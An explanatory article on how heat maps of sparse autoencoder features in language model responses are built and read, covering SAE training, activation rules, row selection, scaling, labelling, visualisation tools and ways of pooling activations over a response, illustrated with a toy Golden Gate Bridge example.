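# Heat maps of sparse autoencoder features in language model responses: how they are made and what they show

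## What a feature heat map is and what it is made from

A feature heat map is a grid for studying what happens inside a language model while it reads or writes text. Pieces of the text run along one side, and internal concepts, called features, run along the other. The colour of each cell represents a number that relates one feature to one piece of text. The features come from a sparse autoencoder (SAE), a small second network that researchers train to break the model's internal numbers into parts that people can name. Feature heat maps are used in mechanistic interpretability, the branch of AI research that tries to reverse-engineer the computations of neural networks. Their form varies somewhat between research groups, open tools and AI companies.

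Suppose someone asks a model when the Golden Gate Bridge opened, and the response is "It opened in 1937." An invented map of that response, with only three features, might look like this, with words in place of shades of colour:

| Feature | It | opened | in | 1937 | . |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| bridges and landmarks | strong | medium | weak | weak | blank |
| four-digit years | blank | blank | weak | strong | blank |
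| sentence endings | blank | blank | blank | blank | strong |

How much this map tells us about the model's reasoning depends on where the numbers behind the colours come from. A reader might conclude from it that the model was thinking about the bridge, then turned to dates, then finished its sentence.

### Tokens, layers and the residual stream

A language model reads and writes tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The example has five: "It", "opened", "in", "1937" and the full stop. (Many models would split the year into shorter pieces.) The model turns each token into a vector, which is a list of numbers, and passes the vectors through a stack of layers. This gives one vector for every token at every layer (Shu, Wu and colleagues, 2025, *A Survey on Sparse Autoencoders*). Qwen3-8B, a fairly small open model, has 36 layers and vectors of 4,096 numbers, so a five-token response produces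 737,280 numbers.

A layer does not replace the vector it receives. It computes something from the vector and adds the result back in, first in an attention block, which brings in information from earlier tokens, and then in a feed-forward block known as an MLP:

x → x + attention(x) → x + MLP(x)

Anthropic's *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (2021) introduced the term residual stream for this running sum. Because every layer adds to the same sum, later layers can use information that earlier ones put there. *Talking Heads* found that two language models do this by writing features into small subspaces of the residual stream, which later layers read. Most feature heat maps start from the residual stream at one chosen layer.

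The model produces each token from the final vector at the token before it. In the example, the vector at "in" yields the probabilities from which "1937" is chosen, and "1937" gets its own vector only when the model processes it in the next step. The strongest cell in the "four-digit years" row is at "1937", so it could not have caused the year, though it could have affected the full stop that follows.

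### Why the rows are not neurons

The obvious candidates for the rows of such a map are the model's neurons, the individual units inside each layer. Researchers tried these first and found that many are polysemantic, meaning that one neuron responds to several unrelated things. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) describes a neuron in a small language model that responds to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests (the messages browsers send to web servers) and Korean text. A reader could learn very little from a bright cell in that neuron's row. The usual explanation is superposition, in which a network represents more features than it has neurons by giving each feature its own combination of neurons, so that every neuron takes part in many features. *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022) demonstrated the effect in small artificial networks. It can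 arise in training if each feature is rare in the data, because rare features seldom occur together and so seldom interfere with each other.

Superposition may not be the whole story. Bricken and colleagues also tried to train models without it and still got mixed neurons, and they explain why with a small calculation. Take a single neuron that is either on or off, and four equally common situations, A to D, each of which calls for a different next token. If the neuron fires only for A, the model predicts A perfectly and has to guess among three tokens the rest of the time, for an average loss of ¾ ln 3, or about 0.8. If the neuron fires for both A and B, the model always guesses between two tokens, and the loss is ln 2, about 0.7. The mixed neuron wins. They concluded that changing the architecture would not produce readable neurons, and that it was better to leave the model as it is and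 decompose its vectors afterwards. (*Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026) has since reopened the question of whether neurons will do after all.)

### How a sparse autoencoder works

An SAE takes the vector x for one token at one layer and rewrites it as a weighted sum of directions from a long, fixed list. Each direction is a feature, and its weight is the feature's activation at that token. This only makes sense if networks represent concepts as directions, an assumption called the linear representation hypothesis.

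The first half of the SAE, the encoder, gives every feature a raw score. For feature number i, it multiplies x by a learned list of weights wᵢ and adds a learned constant cᵢ. An activation rule σ then turns most of the scores into zero:

fᵢ = σ(wᵢ · x + cᵢ)

The second half, the decoder, tries to rebuild the original vector from the few activations that survive:

x̂ = b + f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + … + fₘdₘ

Here dᵢ is the direction of feature i, b is a constant vector, and m is the number of features, which is much larger than the number of entries in x. At the token "1937", the sum might contain a large multiple of the "four-digit years" direction, a small multiple of the "bridges and landmarks" direction, and about a hundred other terms that the toy map leaves out.

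Training adjusts all these weights, over a very large number of tokens, to make a loss small. Bussmann, Leask and Nanda (2024), in *BatchTopK Sparse Autoencoders*, give its general form, which apart from an extra term used in some designs is:

L = ‖x − x̂‖² + λS(f)

The first term is the reconstruction error, the squared distance between the real vector and the rebuilt one. S(f) is a penalty for using too many features, and λ sets how much the penalty counts. Using more features can bring the sum closer to x, but it also raises the penalty. Nothing in the loss refers to meaning, so the SAE learns a direction for a concept such as bridges or years only if that direction helps to rebuild vectors with few features. *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* (Lamsiyah, Danilov and colleagues, 2026), a review of 138 studies, accordingly treats the recovery of a particular concept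 as a separate matter from a low loss. The features are labelled afterwards, usually by another language model that looks at the texts on which each feature is most active.

SAEs commonly use four activation rules. ReLU, the oldest, sets negative scores to zero and leaves positive ones unchanged. SAEs that use ReLU need a penalty to limit the number of active features, usually L1, the sum of all the activations. This penalty grows with the size of each activation as well as with the number of active features, so the SAE learns to produce activations that are too small, a problem called shrinkage.

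TopK drops the penalty and keeps the k highest scores at each token; *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* (2024) applied it to GPT-2 and GPT-4. BatchTopK, from Bussmann and colleagues, pools the scores of a batch of n tokens and keeps the n × k highest, so some tokens get more than k features and others fewer. JumpReLU gives each feature its own learned threshold, sets scores below it to zero and leaves scores above it unchanged. Rajamanoharan, Lieberum and colleagues (2024), in *Jumping Ahead*, pair it with a penalty on the number of active features (L0), which avoids shrinkage. This count changes in jumps, so it has no useful gradient for training, and they use an approximate one instead.

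To illustrate the differences with made-up scores, suppose five features score 4.0, 2.5, 1.8, 0.3 and −1.2 at one token and 0.9, 0.4, −0.1, −0.6 and −2.0 at another.

| Rule | Setting | Kept at the first token | Kept at the second token |
|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU | none | 4.0, 2.5, 1.8, 0.3 | 0.9, 0.4 |
| TopK | k = 2 | 4.0, 2.5 | 0.9, 0.4 |
| BatchTopK | k = 2 on average | 4.0, 2.5, 1.8 | 0.9 |
| JumpReLU | threshold 0.5 for all | 4.0, 2.5, 1.8 | 0.9 |

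The choice of rule affects the finished map. Under TopK, the third feature is blank at the first token because two others scored higher, although its own score of 1.8 is twice the highest score at the second token. The blank therefore doesn't mean that the concept is absent. BatchTopK and JumpReLU give the same result here because, after training, a BatchTopK SAE has no batch to compare with and switches to a single fixed threshold, estimated from its training batches. Bussmann and colleagues found that their BatchTopK SAE activated one feature on some tokens and more than 80 on others. The tokens with very few active features were mostly the marker that opens a text, where there is little to represent.

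### How sparse, and how complete

The SAEs in *Turn-Averaged SAEs for Feature Discovery and Long-Context Attribution* (Der, Kamath and Thompson, 2026) have 32,768 features, of which an average of 128, or one in 256, are active at a time. The full map of the five-token response would then have 163,840 cells, of which about 640 are not blank. Other recent SAEs are similarly sparse or sparser. *Qwen-Scope* (Qwen Team, 2026), a public collection that covers every layer of seven models, keeps 50 or 100 features active out of roughly 32,000 to 128,000. *Gemma Scope 2* (McDougall, Conmy and colleagues, 2025) offers SAEs with up to a million features for Google's Gemma 3 models, with between 10 and 150 active. It also includes SAEs for the outputs of attention and MLP blocks, so anyone drawing a map has to choose a site as well as a layer and an SAE size.

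The features never account for the whole vector. In *Scaling Monosemanticity*, Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024) trained three SAEs on the middle layer of Claude 3 Sonnet, an Anthropic production model at the time. The largest had about 34 million features, and all three explained at least 65% of the variance in the model's vectors. In the ordinary per-token SAE of Der and colleagues, the squared error was 16% of the squared size of the vectors. The heat map has no row for the part of the vector that the features miss, though the model can still use it.

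Concepts can also be missing from the list. Claude 3 Sonnet could name all the London boroughs, but Templeton and colleagues found features for only about 60% of them in their largest SAE. Whether a concept had a feature depended closely on how often it came up in the training data. Common chemical elements almost always had one, while most rare elements did not. The same skew affects which topics have many features. In *Mapping LLMs with Sparse Autoencoders*, Hussein, Raval and colleagues (2025) charted 16,384 features of an SAE for a Gemma model and found that many were devoted to programming.

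The size of the SAE also changes the rows. A single "San Francisco" feature in the smallest SAE for Claude 3 Sonnet became two features in the middle one and eleven in the largest. With enough features, a specialised feature can also fire in place of a general one on some tokens, which is called absorption. For example, a "Golden Gate Bridge" feature might fire where a "bridges and landmarks" feature should, leaving the general feature's row blank at the token where a reader would look for it. Lamsiyah and colleagues therefore warn against treating an inactive feature as proof that the information is absent.

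### From saliency maps to feature maps

Feature heat maps descend from saliency maps, which researchers developed in the 2010s for image classifiers. A saliency map colours each pixel of a photograph by how much a small change to that pixel would change the network's score for a class such as "dog". The same method can colour each word of a text input. For the answer "1937", it might highlight "Golden Gate Bridge" and "open" in the question. A saliency map scores only the raw input, so it can't show anything the network computes between question and answer, such as the idea of a landmark or the expectation of a year. The rows of a feature heat map are meant to show these intermediate concepts, but they depend on the SAE and the feature labels, neither of which a saliency map needs.

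A more direct precursor of the feature heat map, which stacks many highlighted texts into one grid, is the highlighted text in the early SAE papers. Bricken and colleagues published a view of 25 texts that showed all the features active on each token. Templeton and colleagues printed short excerpts for one feature at a time, with each token shaded from white for no activation to orange for the strongest. Their best-known example is a Golden Gate Bridge feature. Nearly all of its strongest activations fall on mentions of the bridge, and it also fires on the opening sentence of the bridge's Wikipedia article in several other languages. In another display, they highlighted several features for elements of computer code on the same program, which looked like the syntax colouring in a code editor.

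Feature heat maps look much like saliency maps, which show estimated influence on a particular output. The orange shading in a feature heat map instead shows the feature's activation, which is calculated without reference to any output.

### Three quantities that a cell can hold

The simplest number to put in a cell is the activation fᵢ. Computing it takes one run of the model and one pass through the encoder. If the label is right, a high activation means that the concept is present at that token, in the sense that the model's vector contains the feature's direction. Low activations are harder to interpret. The Golden Gate Bridge feature responds weakly to other bridges and monuments, so a pale cell in its row may reflect one of those instead.

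Attribution estimates how much a feature mattered to a specific output, often compared with an alternative, such as "1937" against "1936". It uses the gradient, the slope of the output with respect to the model's internal vector, to predict how the output would change if the feature were off at that token. The ablation effect is the measured change in the output when the feature is set to zero at that token and the model is run again. Measuring it is much slower because every active feature at every token needs its own run, which would mean about 640 runs for the five-token response. Templeton and colleagues often used attribution first to decide which features to ablate.

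In the toy map, "sentence endings" activates strongly at the full stop. The full stop comes after "1937", so this activation could not have influenced the choice of year, and its attribution to "1937" is exactly zero.

Templeton and colleagues gave Claude 3 Sonnet a prompt that asked for the capital of the state where Kobe Bryant played basketball. The intermediate steps to the answer, Sacramento, are that Bryant played for the Los Angeles Lakers and that Los Angeles is in California. The model had features for these steps, and ablating them affected its choice of Sacramento over Albany. Yet the Lakers feature ranked only 70th by activation, and the California feature 97th. Only three of the ten most active features were among the ten with the largest ablation effects, compared with eight of the ten with the highest attribution. A map coloured by activation and limited to its ten brightest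 rows would have left out most of the features that mattered on this prompt. The researchers call the example "somewhat cherry-picked", and on some other prompts attribution and ablation mostly identified features of the wording or of the output itself. The example still shows that how active a feature is can differ greatly from how much it affects the answer.

Attribution may misestimate the effect of switching a feature off completely, because a slope describes small changes and this may be a large one. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a book-length treatment of deep learning theory, recommends using high attributions to choose which features to check by ablation or similar interventions.

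Ablation comes closest to showing why the model answered as it did, but its results can mislead. Subtracting feature i's contribution from the original vector, x − fᵢdᵢ, removes the feature and leaves the reconstruction error unchanged. Replacing x with the SAE's version of it would also remove the error, so the measured change would have two causes. Even when the error is preserved, removing a feature the model used may change nothing if the model has a second route to the same answer. Lamsiyah and colleagues also describe the reverse case, in which an edit changes the answer through a route the model doesn't normally use. They count features that are merely active together as weak evidence for a mechanism and an intervention with the predicted effect as moderate evidence, while stronger evidence has to rule out alternative explanations.

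*Qwen-Scope* includes a case that combines evidence from activations with evidence from an intervention. A Qwen3 model, prompted in English, unexpectedly mixed Chinese into its response. The Qwen Team ranked the features by activation and found a Chinese-language feature near the top, as one would expect for a response containing Chinese. They then suppressed the feature while the model wrote, which removed the Chinese and left the English response intact. This second step connects the feature to the behaviour, but it doesn't explain why the feature became active on an English prompt.

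## Building a map step by step

To build a feature heat map, a researcher needs a model whose internal vectors are accessible, an SAE for one of its layers and a text to study. The procedure fits into a few lines of pseudocode:

```
ids  = tokenize(prompt + response)
X    = residual_stream(model, ids, layer)    # one vector per token
F    = sae.encode(X)                         # tokens × features

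keep = response tokens, without special tokens
rows = features active on less than 1% of corpus tokens
rows = the 20 of these with the highest max(F[t, i] for t in keep)

for each feature i in rows:
    for each word w in keep:
        v = max(F[t, i] for t in w) / corpus_max[i]
        paint cell (label[i], w) with colour min(v, 1)
```

The 1% cut-off, the 20 rows and the use of the maximum are example settings. People choose different ones, which can make maps of the same response look quite different.

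### Choosing the model, the SAE and the layer

The response usually comes from a chat model, but many public SAEs are trained on base models, which have had only the initial training on general text. The Qwen Team trained the *Qwen-Scope* SAEs on the base versions of six models and the chat version of one, Qwen3.5-27B. There is some evidence that the training text matters too. In *Understanding and Steering Llama 3 with Sparse Autoencoders*, a 2024 report, the interpretability company Goodfire found that SAEs trained on other kinds of text transferred less well to chat than one trained on real conversations. Goodfire suspects that many features that affect a chat model's behaviour are active on the special tokens marking conversation turns, which web text lacks.

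McDougall and colleagues generally recommend 64,000 or 256,000 features for their Gemma 3 SAEs, with 30 to 60 active per token. They offer the widest choice of SAEs at 25%, 50%, 65% and 85% of the way through the model.

The best layer depends on the concept. *ConceptViz* (Li, Wen and colleagues, 2025) presents a visual tool that helps users choose a layer of Gemma 2 2B, a small model with 26 layers. The user types a concept, and the tool finds the 10, 100 and 1,000 feature labels closest to it in meaning across all layers. It then ranks the layers by how many of those labels each one supplies, and averages the three rankings. For "plant", the close matches were concentrated in the early layers, and the user chose the fourth. For "superhero", the user chose layer 11. The search uses only the labels, not the activations, so it can miss a poorly labeled feature.

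### From text to activations

The model should process the prompt and the response together, including the tokens that mark the turns. A feature's activation at one token depends on everything before it, so cutting earlier text changes the activation. *Exploring Text Classification Models with Sparse Autoencoders* (Kerrigan, Barr and Bertini, 2026) describes this problem in its own tool, which displays short snippets around a feature's strongest activations. When a user copies a snippet into the tool's test box, the activations may not match those in the original text.

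One pass of the model over the finished text is enough to collect the vectors. Each vector depends only on its own token and earlier ones, so the model computes the same vectors as it did while writing, apart from rounding. SAELens, a free software library, loads an SAE with one command and encodes the vectors with another. For 128 tokens in Gemma 2 2B, the input is a table of 128 × 2,304 numbers, and the output has one column for each of about 16,000 features. The encoder accepts any vectors of the right length, so using vectors from the wrong layer produces a meaningless map without an error message.

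The output soon becomes too large to read. For a response of 500 tokens, an SAE on one layer with 32,768 features, 128 of them active at each token, gives a grid of 16.4 million cells, of which 64,000 are filled. Similar SAEs on all 32 layers of a model such as Llama 3.1 8B would fill about two million cells. A map with 20 rows has 10,000 cells, many of them blank, so most of the work in making a map is deciding what to leave out.

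### Special tokens and features that fire everywhere

Many models place a special token, which users don't see, at the start of every text. This token often has the largest numbers in the grid. Its activations can be so high that they obscure the other results, according to Lin (2025) in *New Features, Tools, and Our Podcast*, an update on Neuronpedia, a website for exploring features.

These numbers may also mean very little. He, Shu and colleagues (2024), in *Llama Scope*, excluded the tokens that open and close a text when they trained SAEs for Llama 3.1 8B. The Qwen Team filtered out extremely large vectors, which in two of their models came mostly from the first token. An SAE still returns activations for such a token, but they may be inaccurate because it wasn't trained on them. Hiding that token's column is therefore safe. It is harder to decide whether to hide the tokens that mark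 turns, because if Goodfire is right, some of the features that shape a chat response are active there.

Some features are active on so many tokens that their rows carry little information. The usual measure of how often a feature is active is its density, the share of tokens in a large reference corpus on which it is active. One feature on Neuronpedia, labelled "phrases related to website features and user engagement", has a density of 0.006%, which is about 190 of the 3.1 million tokens in the reference corpus there (24,576 texts of 128 tokens each). Lin's update added a slider that hides features above a chosen density.

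The filter can also remove useful rows. When Lin searched an SAE for a feature for words beginning with "z", he raised the density limit because he expected such a general feature to be active in more texts than a specific one like "zebra". The feature he found was active on all 427 words beginning with "z" in a list of English Scrabble words. In the toy map, a feature for sentence endings would probably be active on several percent of tokens, so the 1% cut-off in the pseudocode would delete it.

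### Choosing the rows

Suppose the researcher keeps all three rows of the toy map, and the SAE gives the following activations (invented afresh, in place of the earlier shades):

| Feature | It | opened | in | 1937 | . | Tokens active | Highest | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| bridges and landmarks | 3 | 3 | 2 | 3 | 1 | 5 | 3 | 12 |
| four-digit years | 0 | 0 | 1 | 9 | 0 | 2 | 9 | 10 |
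| sentence endings | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 6 | 1 | 6 | 6 |

Ranking the features by highest activation puts years first and bridges last. If they are ranked by the number of active tokens instead, bridges moves to first place and years to second, so a map with room for only one row would show bridges instead of years. Neuronpedia uses both rankings. One of its searches covers a whole text and sorts by highest activation by default, while the token-by-token search that Lin describes sorts by the number of active tokens. Ranking by the sum of activations also puts bridges first here, and in long responses sums tend to favour features that are weakly active throughout.

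Neuronpedia also lets users select tokens and rank features by their summed activation on those tokens alone. In its example sentence about Charles Dickens's novel *Great Expectations*, selecting the two words of the title brings up a feature that is active on "Great".

Researchers can also choose features by comparing two sets of texts, one with some property, such as a style, and one without it. The Qwen Team describes this contrastive method for steering, where researchers look for the features whose average activation differs most between the sets. For a heat map, the method would rank features low if almost any English answer activates them. But researchers must decide in advance what to look for, and the resulting map can't show that something else was more important.

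### Where the labels come from

An SAE numbers its features but does not name them. Paulo, Mallen and colleagues (2025), in *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models*, built an open pipeline that writes labels in three steps:

1. Run the model and the SAE over 10 million tokens of text and record where each feature is active.
2. For each feature, pick 40 passages of 32 tokens in which it is active, and mark the active tokens and their strengths.
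3. Give the passages to another language model, here Llama 3.1 70B, and ask for a short description of what they share.

They put the cost at $200 per million features, which is about $7 for an SAE with 32,768.

A feature's label depends on the passages used to write it. Paulo and colleagues found that labels written from only the strongest activations are often concise and specific but miss much of what else activates the feature. Such labels therefore suit the bright cells of a map better than the pale ones. When they sampled evenly from every level of activation, some labels became too broad to be useful. They also expect their pipeline to do badly on features that depend on longer stretches of text, because the passages it uses are short.

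Some features are best described by the words the model tends to write next. Paulo and colleagues give the example of a feature that makes the model produce words about reputation, although the texts that activate it have no simple theme. Neuronpedia's labelling recipe *np_max-act-logits* shows the labelling model both the 24 tokens around each peak and the ten output tokens that the feature promotes most. A newer version, *np_acts-logits-general*, uses the same material with fewer instructions and is intended for stronger labelling models.

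Goodfire had Claude write the labels for its Llama 3 SAE from examples at all levels of activation. This often worked poorly for the most influential features, because many of them are active on punctuation and special tokens. Claude tended to describe the token itself and miss the information about the context that the model had stored there. A row labelled "full stops" may therefore also reflect information about the context. The accuracy of labels in general has to be tested separately.

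### Putting the rows on one scale

The numbers in different rows are comparable only if every feature's direction has the same length. An activation of 3 on a direction of length 2 adds as much to the rebuilt vector as an activation of 6 on a direction of length 1. He et al. therefore rescale their SAEs after training so that every direction has length 1 and the activation alone measures the feature's strength.

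Even then, raw values can mislead. In the toy map, the years feature reaches 9 and the bridges feature only 3, so on a shared colour scale the bridges row looks faint. But features differ in how high they normally go. Suppose that the highest activations on a reference corpus are 4 for bridges, 12 for years and 8 for sentence endings. Dividing each row by its own maximum gives:

| Feature | It | opened | in | 1937 | . |
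|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| bridges and landmarks | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.50 | 0.75 | 0.25 |
| four-digit years | 0 | 0 | 0.08 | 0.75 | 0 |
| sentence endings | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.75 |

The brightest cells of the three rows, 3, 9 and 6, now have exactly the same colour.

Each feature's scale depends on the single corpus token where it is most active. If one odd text, say a long list of bridges, had pushed the first feature to 12, its brightest cells would fall to 0.25 without any change in the response. A feature that is never active in the corpus has no maximum to divide by. Paulo and colleagues found that 15% of the roughly 131,000 features in one SAE for Gemma 2 9B were never active in their 10 million tokens. With a corpus closer to the SAE's training data, this fell to 1%.

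A percentile threshold is less sensitive to outliers. It colours a cell only if the activation exceeds, for example, 90% of the feature's non-zero activations on the corpus. Suppose the years feature reaches about 9 on almost any year, while the bridges feature is mostly active at low levels, on texts about other monuments. With invented percentages:

| Feature | Brightest cell | Divided by maximum | Corpus activations below it | Coloured at 90%? |
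|---|---|---|---|---|
| bridges and landmarks | 3 | 0.75 | 97% | yes |
| four-digit years | 9 | 0.75 | 60% | no |
| sentence endings | 6 | 0.75 | 40% | no |

Now only the bridges row has any colour. The threshold shows what is unusual about this response, but a reader could easily take the blank cell at "1937" to mean that the model did not represent a year there. The threshold should also be calculated without the zeros. The website feature above is inactive on 99.994% of tokens, so any activation would pass a 99% threshold that included them. The feature has about 190 non-zero activations, so the top 1% is only two tokens, and a very high threshold for such a feature is hardly more stable than the maximum.

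The choice of scale depends on the question. If the feature directions have equal length, raw activations reflect how much each feature contributes to the rebuilt vector. Rescaled activations show how strong an activation is relative to that feature's other activations, which can make a tiny contribution look important.

### Merging tokens and adding colour

Words are easier to read than fragments, so many maps merge the tokens of a word into one column. Suppose the model splits the year 1937 into "19" and "37", and the years feature has activations of 9 and 4 on them. The maximum is 9, the mean is 6.5 and the sum is 13, which is higher than the feature's activation on any single token in the corpus. Using the maximum keeps the merged cell within the scale, but it hides the order of activations within the word, and the activation at "19" could have influenced the choice of "37".

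Activations are never negative, so a single colour running from pale to dark can show them. Attributions need a second colour for negative values, which occur when a feature made the output less likely.

### Which column belongs to which choice

Because the model chooses each token from the vector at the token before it, a researcher can shift every row one column to the right, so that each column holds the activations from which the model chose the token at its head:

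| Feature | It | opened | in | 1937 | . |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| bridges and landmarks | prompt | 3 | 3 | 2 | 3 |
| four-digit years | prompt | 0 | 0 | 1 | 9 |
| sentence endings | prompt | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The strong activation of the years feature has moved to the full stop. Under "1937" its value is only 1, or 0.08 on the rescaled map, which is almost invisible, while the bridges feature is at half its maximum. The row for sentence endings is empty because its only activation now falls after the last visible token. The first column would need numbers from the last token of the prompt. In a chat this is usually a special token that opens the model's turn, so a map without special tokens leaves out the position from which the model produced its first word.

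Shifting the columns doesn't establish what caused the model to produce the year. Attention also carries information forward from every earlier token, including those in the question, and layers after the mapped one can still change the vector at "in". The prediction of a year could be weak at the mapped layer and strong a few layers later.

### Tools for making and reading maps

SAELens computes the numbers, but other software is needed to display them. Its installation page, *Training and Analyzing Sparse Autoencoders (SAEs)*, directs users to sae_vis for displays of features. McDougall (2024), in *SAE Visualizer*, describes two views in sae_vis. One shows the texts in a large corpus on which a single feature is strongest, in the style of Anthropic's early displays. The other lists the features that score highest on a single prompt. According to the *sae-vis announcement post*, the user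 picks the scoring metric and the token from a menu. This makes the column offset easy to account for, since a user studying the choice of "1937" can simply select "in".

Users can do the same kind of work in a browser with Neuronpedia. Its token-by-token search shows the text at the top and the features below. Pointing at a token brings up its strongest features, and pointing at a feature shows the tokens that activated it. For a text about Magna Carta, the first result was a feature for historical references, active on 14 tokens. The user can test or steer a feature without leaving the results. This search covers only one SAE at a time, so comparing layers takes several searches, but the older whole-text search can cover several layers at once.

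Users of ConceptViz start with a concept and choose a feature before they look at text. The tool then shows the feature's activation at each token of any text they enter, and suggests other features that are active on the same tokens. For each of a set of sample texts, it also compares how strongly the feature activates with how close the text's meaning is to the feature's label. In one case, a feature labelled as referring to plants was strongly active on a text in which "plant" meant a factory, which a reader could not have learned from the label and the bright cell in a heat map alone.

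Li and colleagues tested ConceptViz with 12 computer science students, who spent 20 minutes looking for the feature most relevant to negative emotions and another 20 on a concept of their own. On average, the students rated the usefulness of the displays between 4.33 and 4.67 out of 5, with 4.42 for the view that shows activations by token. The ratings are encouraging, but the study did not compare ConceptViz with another tool or report how often the students picked the right feature.

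SAEfarer, a tool from Kerrigan and colleagues, is for models that sort texts into categories. It draws a coloured line under each token to show how active a feature is, and ranks features by their relation to the classifier's decisions. In a model that sorts news articles, for example, a user can look for features associated with science articles that the model mistakes for business news. For each feature, the tool computes what percentage of the articles that activate it have this error. The ranking is based on correlation, so a high percentage doesn't establish that the feature caused the mistakes.

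Five doctoral students tried SAEfarer in a pilot study. They liked the ranking, but most also wanted to see all the features active on a given text, which is what a feature heat map shows. Several wanted to look at groups of features that are active together.

Goodfire's interface combined a chat window with an SAE for Llama 3 8B. It ranked features by attribution instead of activation, and scored each output token using only the tokens before it, which builds in the column offset. It added up each feature's scores across the output tokens and displayed the features with the highest totals. Goodfire found these totals much more reliable for finding features to steer with than separate scores for each token position, which a heat map shows. The company later released a similar service for Llama 3.3 70B. Goodfire's *Mapping the Latent Space of Llama 3.3 70B* says that the company removed about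 3.5% of that SAE's features, including harmful ones and ones that were never active. In an SAE for a smaller Llama model, it removed about 30%. A concept could therefore be missing from the display because of moderation. By February 2026, Goodfire had withdrawn both the interface and the API.

### Open models with public SAEs

Goodfire's SAE for Llama 3.3 70B remains available through Neuronpedia, which by October 2026 listed SAEs for most of the well-known families of open models:

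| Models | Main makers of the SAEs |
|---|---|
| Gemma 2 and Gemma 3 | Google DeepMind |
| Gemma 4 | David Chanin |
| Qwen3 and Qwen3.5 | Qwen Team, Adam Karvonen, David Chanin |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Fudan University, EleutherAI |
| Llama 3.3 70B | Goodfire |
| gpt-oss-20b (OpenAI) | Andy Arditi |
| Olmo 3, 7B and 32B | David Chanin, Bartosz Cywinski |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B | Fudan University |
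| GPT-2 small | OpenAI, Joseph Bloom |

Coverage varies widely within this list. He et al. trained 256 SAEs for Llama 3.1 8B, at four sites in every layer. Llama 3.3 70B has one, at layer 50. Neuronpedia added online access to it in autumn 2025 (*Llama 3.3 70B, Temporal Feature Analysis, Featured Research, gpt-oss-20b*), with batches of up to four prompts of at most 256 tokens each. A 500-token response exceeds this limit, and splitting it would remove the context that the activations depend on.

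Some SAEs are available outside Neuronpedia's list. *OLMo-3-7B-Think Sparse Autoencoders*, released by dams2005 on the model-sharing site Hugging Face, provides a set for a version of Olmo 3 that writes out its reasoning before it answers. Neuronpedia also lists newer models without a matching SAE release, such as DeepSeek-V4-Flash, because it hosts other interpretability tools too. None of this software can be used on models whose weights are secret. Only their developers can map them, as Anthropic has done in a system card for one of its Claude models.

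## Summarising a whole response: sum, maximum or average

A map of a long response has too many cells to read one by one, so researchers often pool each feature's row into a single score. These scores show which features stand out in the response overall and let researchers compare many responses. Some features still tell a reader little. In *Circuits Updates*, a digest of early results from Anthropic's interpretability team, Der, Kamath and Thompson (2026) call many features "boring" because they track syntax or word choice.

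For a feature with activations f(1) to f(n) on the n tokens of a response, the usual rules are:

sum = f(1) + f(2) + … + f(n)

mean = sum / n

maximum = the largest of f(1), …, f(n)

Some researchers instead keep only the activation at the last token. On the toy map, the four rules give:

| Feature | Sum | Mean | Maximum | Last token |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| bridges and landmarks | 12 | 2.4 | 3 | 1 |
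| four-digit years | 10 | 2.0 | 9 | 0 |
| sentence endings | 6 | 1.2 | 6 | 6 |

Any of the three features can rank first, depending on how the response is summarised. As before, the bridge feature ranks first by sum and the year feature by maximum, but the sentence-ending feature ranks first when only the last token is used.

Within one response, the sum and the mean rank features in the same order, because every sum is divided by the same number of tokens. They differ when responses vary in length. If the model wrote ten sentences with the same activations as this one, the sum for bridges would rise from 12 to 120, while the mean would stay at 2.4. The maximum would stay at 3 here, but it tends to be higher in longer texts because each extra token is another chance for a high value.

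The mean can hide a feature that is active on only a few tokens. In a 500-token response that mentioned a single year, the years feature would average only 0.02. *Mechanistic Decomposition of Sentence Representations* (2025) points out that the mean also can't distinguish a steady feature from one with a rare spike. Over ten tokens, a feature with an activation of 1 on every token and a feature with an activation of 10 on one token and 0 on the rest both average 1.

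The argument for using the last token is that only its vector can draw on the whole text. *Follow the Features* (2026) compared last-token activations with the mean when using SAE features to choose training examples for a language model. The model trained on examples chosen by last-token activations scored 2.24% on AlpacaEval, a test of following instructions, against 1.96% with the mean. On a second group of benchmarks, the scores were 31.50% and 31.46%. These gaps are small, and nobody has to read the list of features when it is used to choose training data. In a heat map, the last token of a response is often a full stop or a special token, whose features are hard to label.

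### Averaging before the SAE instead of after

All these rules pool activations that the SAE has already computed. Averaging the model's vectors first and running the SAE once on the result gives different numbers. The encoder's raw score is a weighted sum plus a constant, so the raw score of the average vector equals the average of the tokens' raw scores, including negative scores that the activation rule would have set to zero.

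Suppose the three zeros in the years row come from raw scores of −4, −5 and −6. The row's five raw scores are then −4, −5, 1, 9 and −6, which average −1, and ReLU turns that average into zero. The bridges feature has no negative scores, so its average stays at 2.4. Averaging before applying ReLU therefore removes the feature that peaks on one word and keeps the one that is active throughout the response.

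Der and colleagues describe this averaging as a low-pass filter, which keeps the slow changes in a signal and removes the fast ones. A topic or tone pushes the vectors at many positions in a similar direction, so its effect remains in the average. Information about the current word and the next one changes from token to token and mostly cancels out.

An ordinary SAE handles such averages badly because its training contained none. Its reconstruction error, about 16% for single tokens, rose to 35.5% for averaged turns. Der and colleagues therefore trained a turn-averaged SAE, which learns from averages alone. A turn is one message from the user or the assistant. For a turn T with |T| tokens, the input and the loss are:

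x̄ = (1/|T|) Σₜ xₜ

L = ‖x̄ − x̂‖²

Here x̂ is the SAE's reconstruction of x̄. The loss has no penalty for active features because the SAE uses BatchTopK. The architecture and training code stay the same. The vectors came from layer 19 of the chat model Qwen-2.5-7B-Instruct, about 70% of the way through the model. They were recorded as it processed the assistant's turns in LMSYS-Chat-1M, a collection of real conversations with chatbots. One pass over the data supplied about 1.58 million averaged turns, compared with 266 million tokens for the ordinary SAE used as a baseline.

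The turn-averaged SAE had an error of 9.7% on new turns. A heat map made with it has one column per turn and about 128 filled cells in each column, whether the turn has five tokens or 500. The map no longer shows where in the turn a feature was active. The same SAE cannot recover this detail, because its error on single tokens was 180%, worse than guessing a vector of zeros. Der and colleagues also use the turn-averaged features to build smaller attribution graphs.

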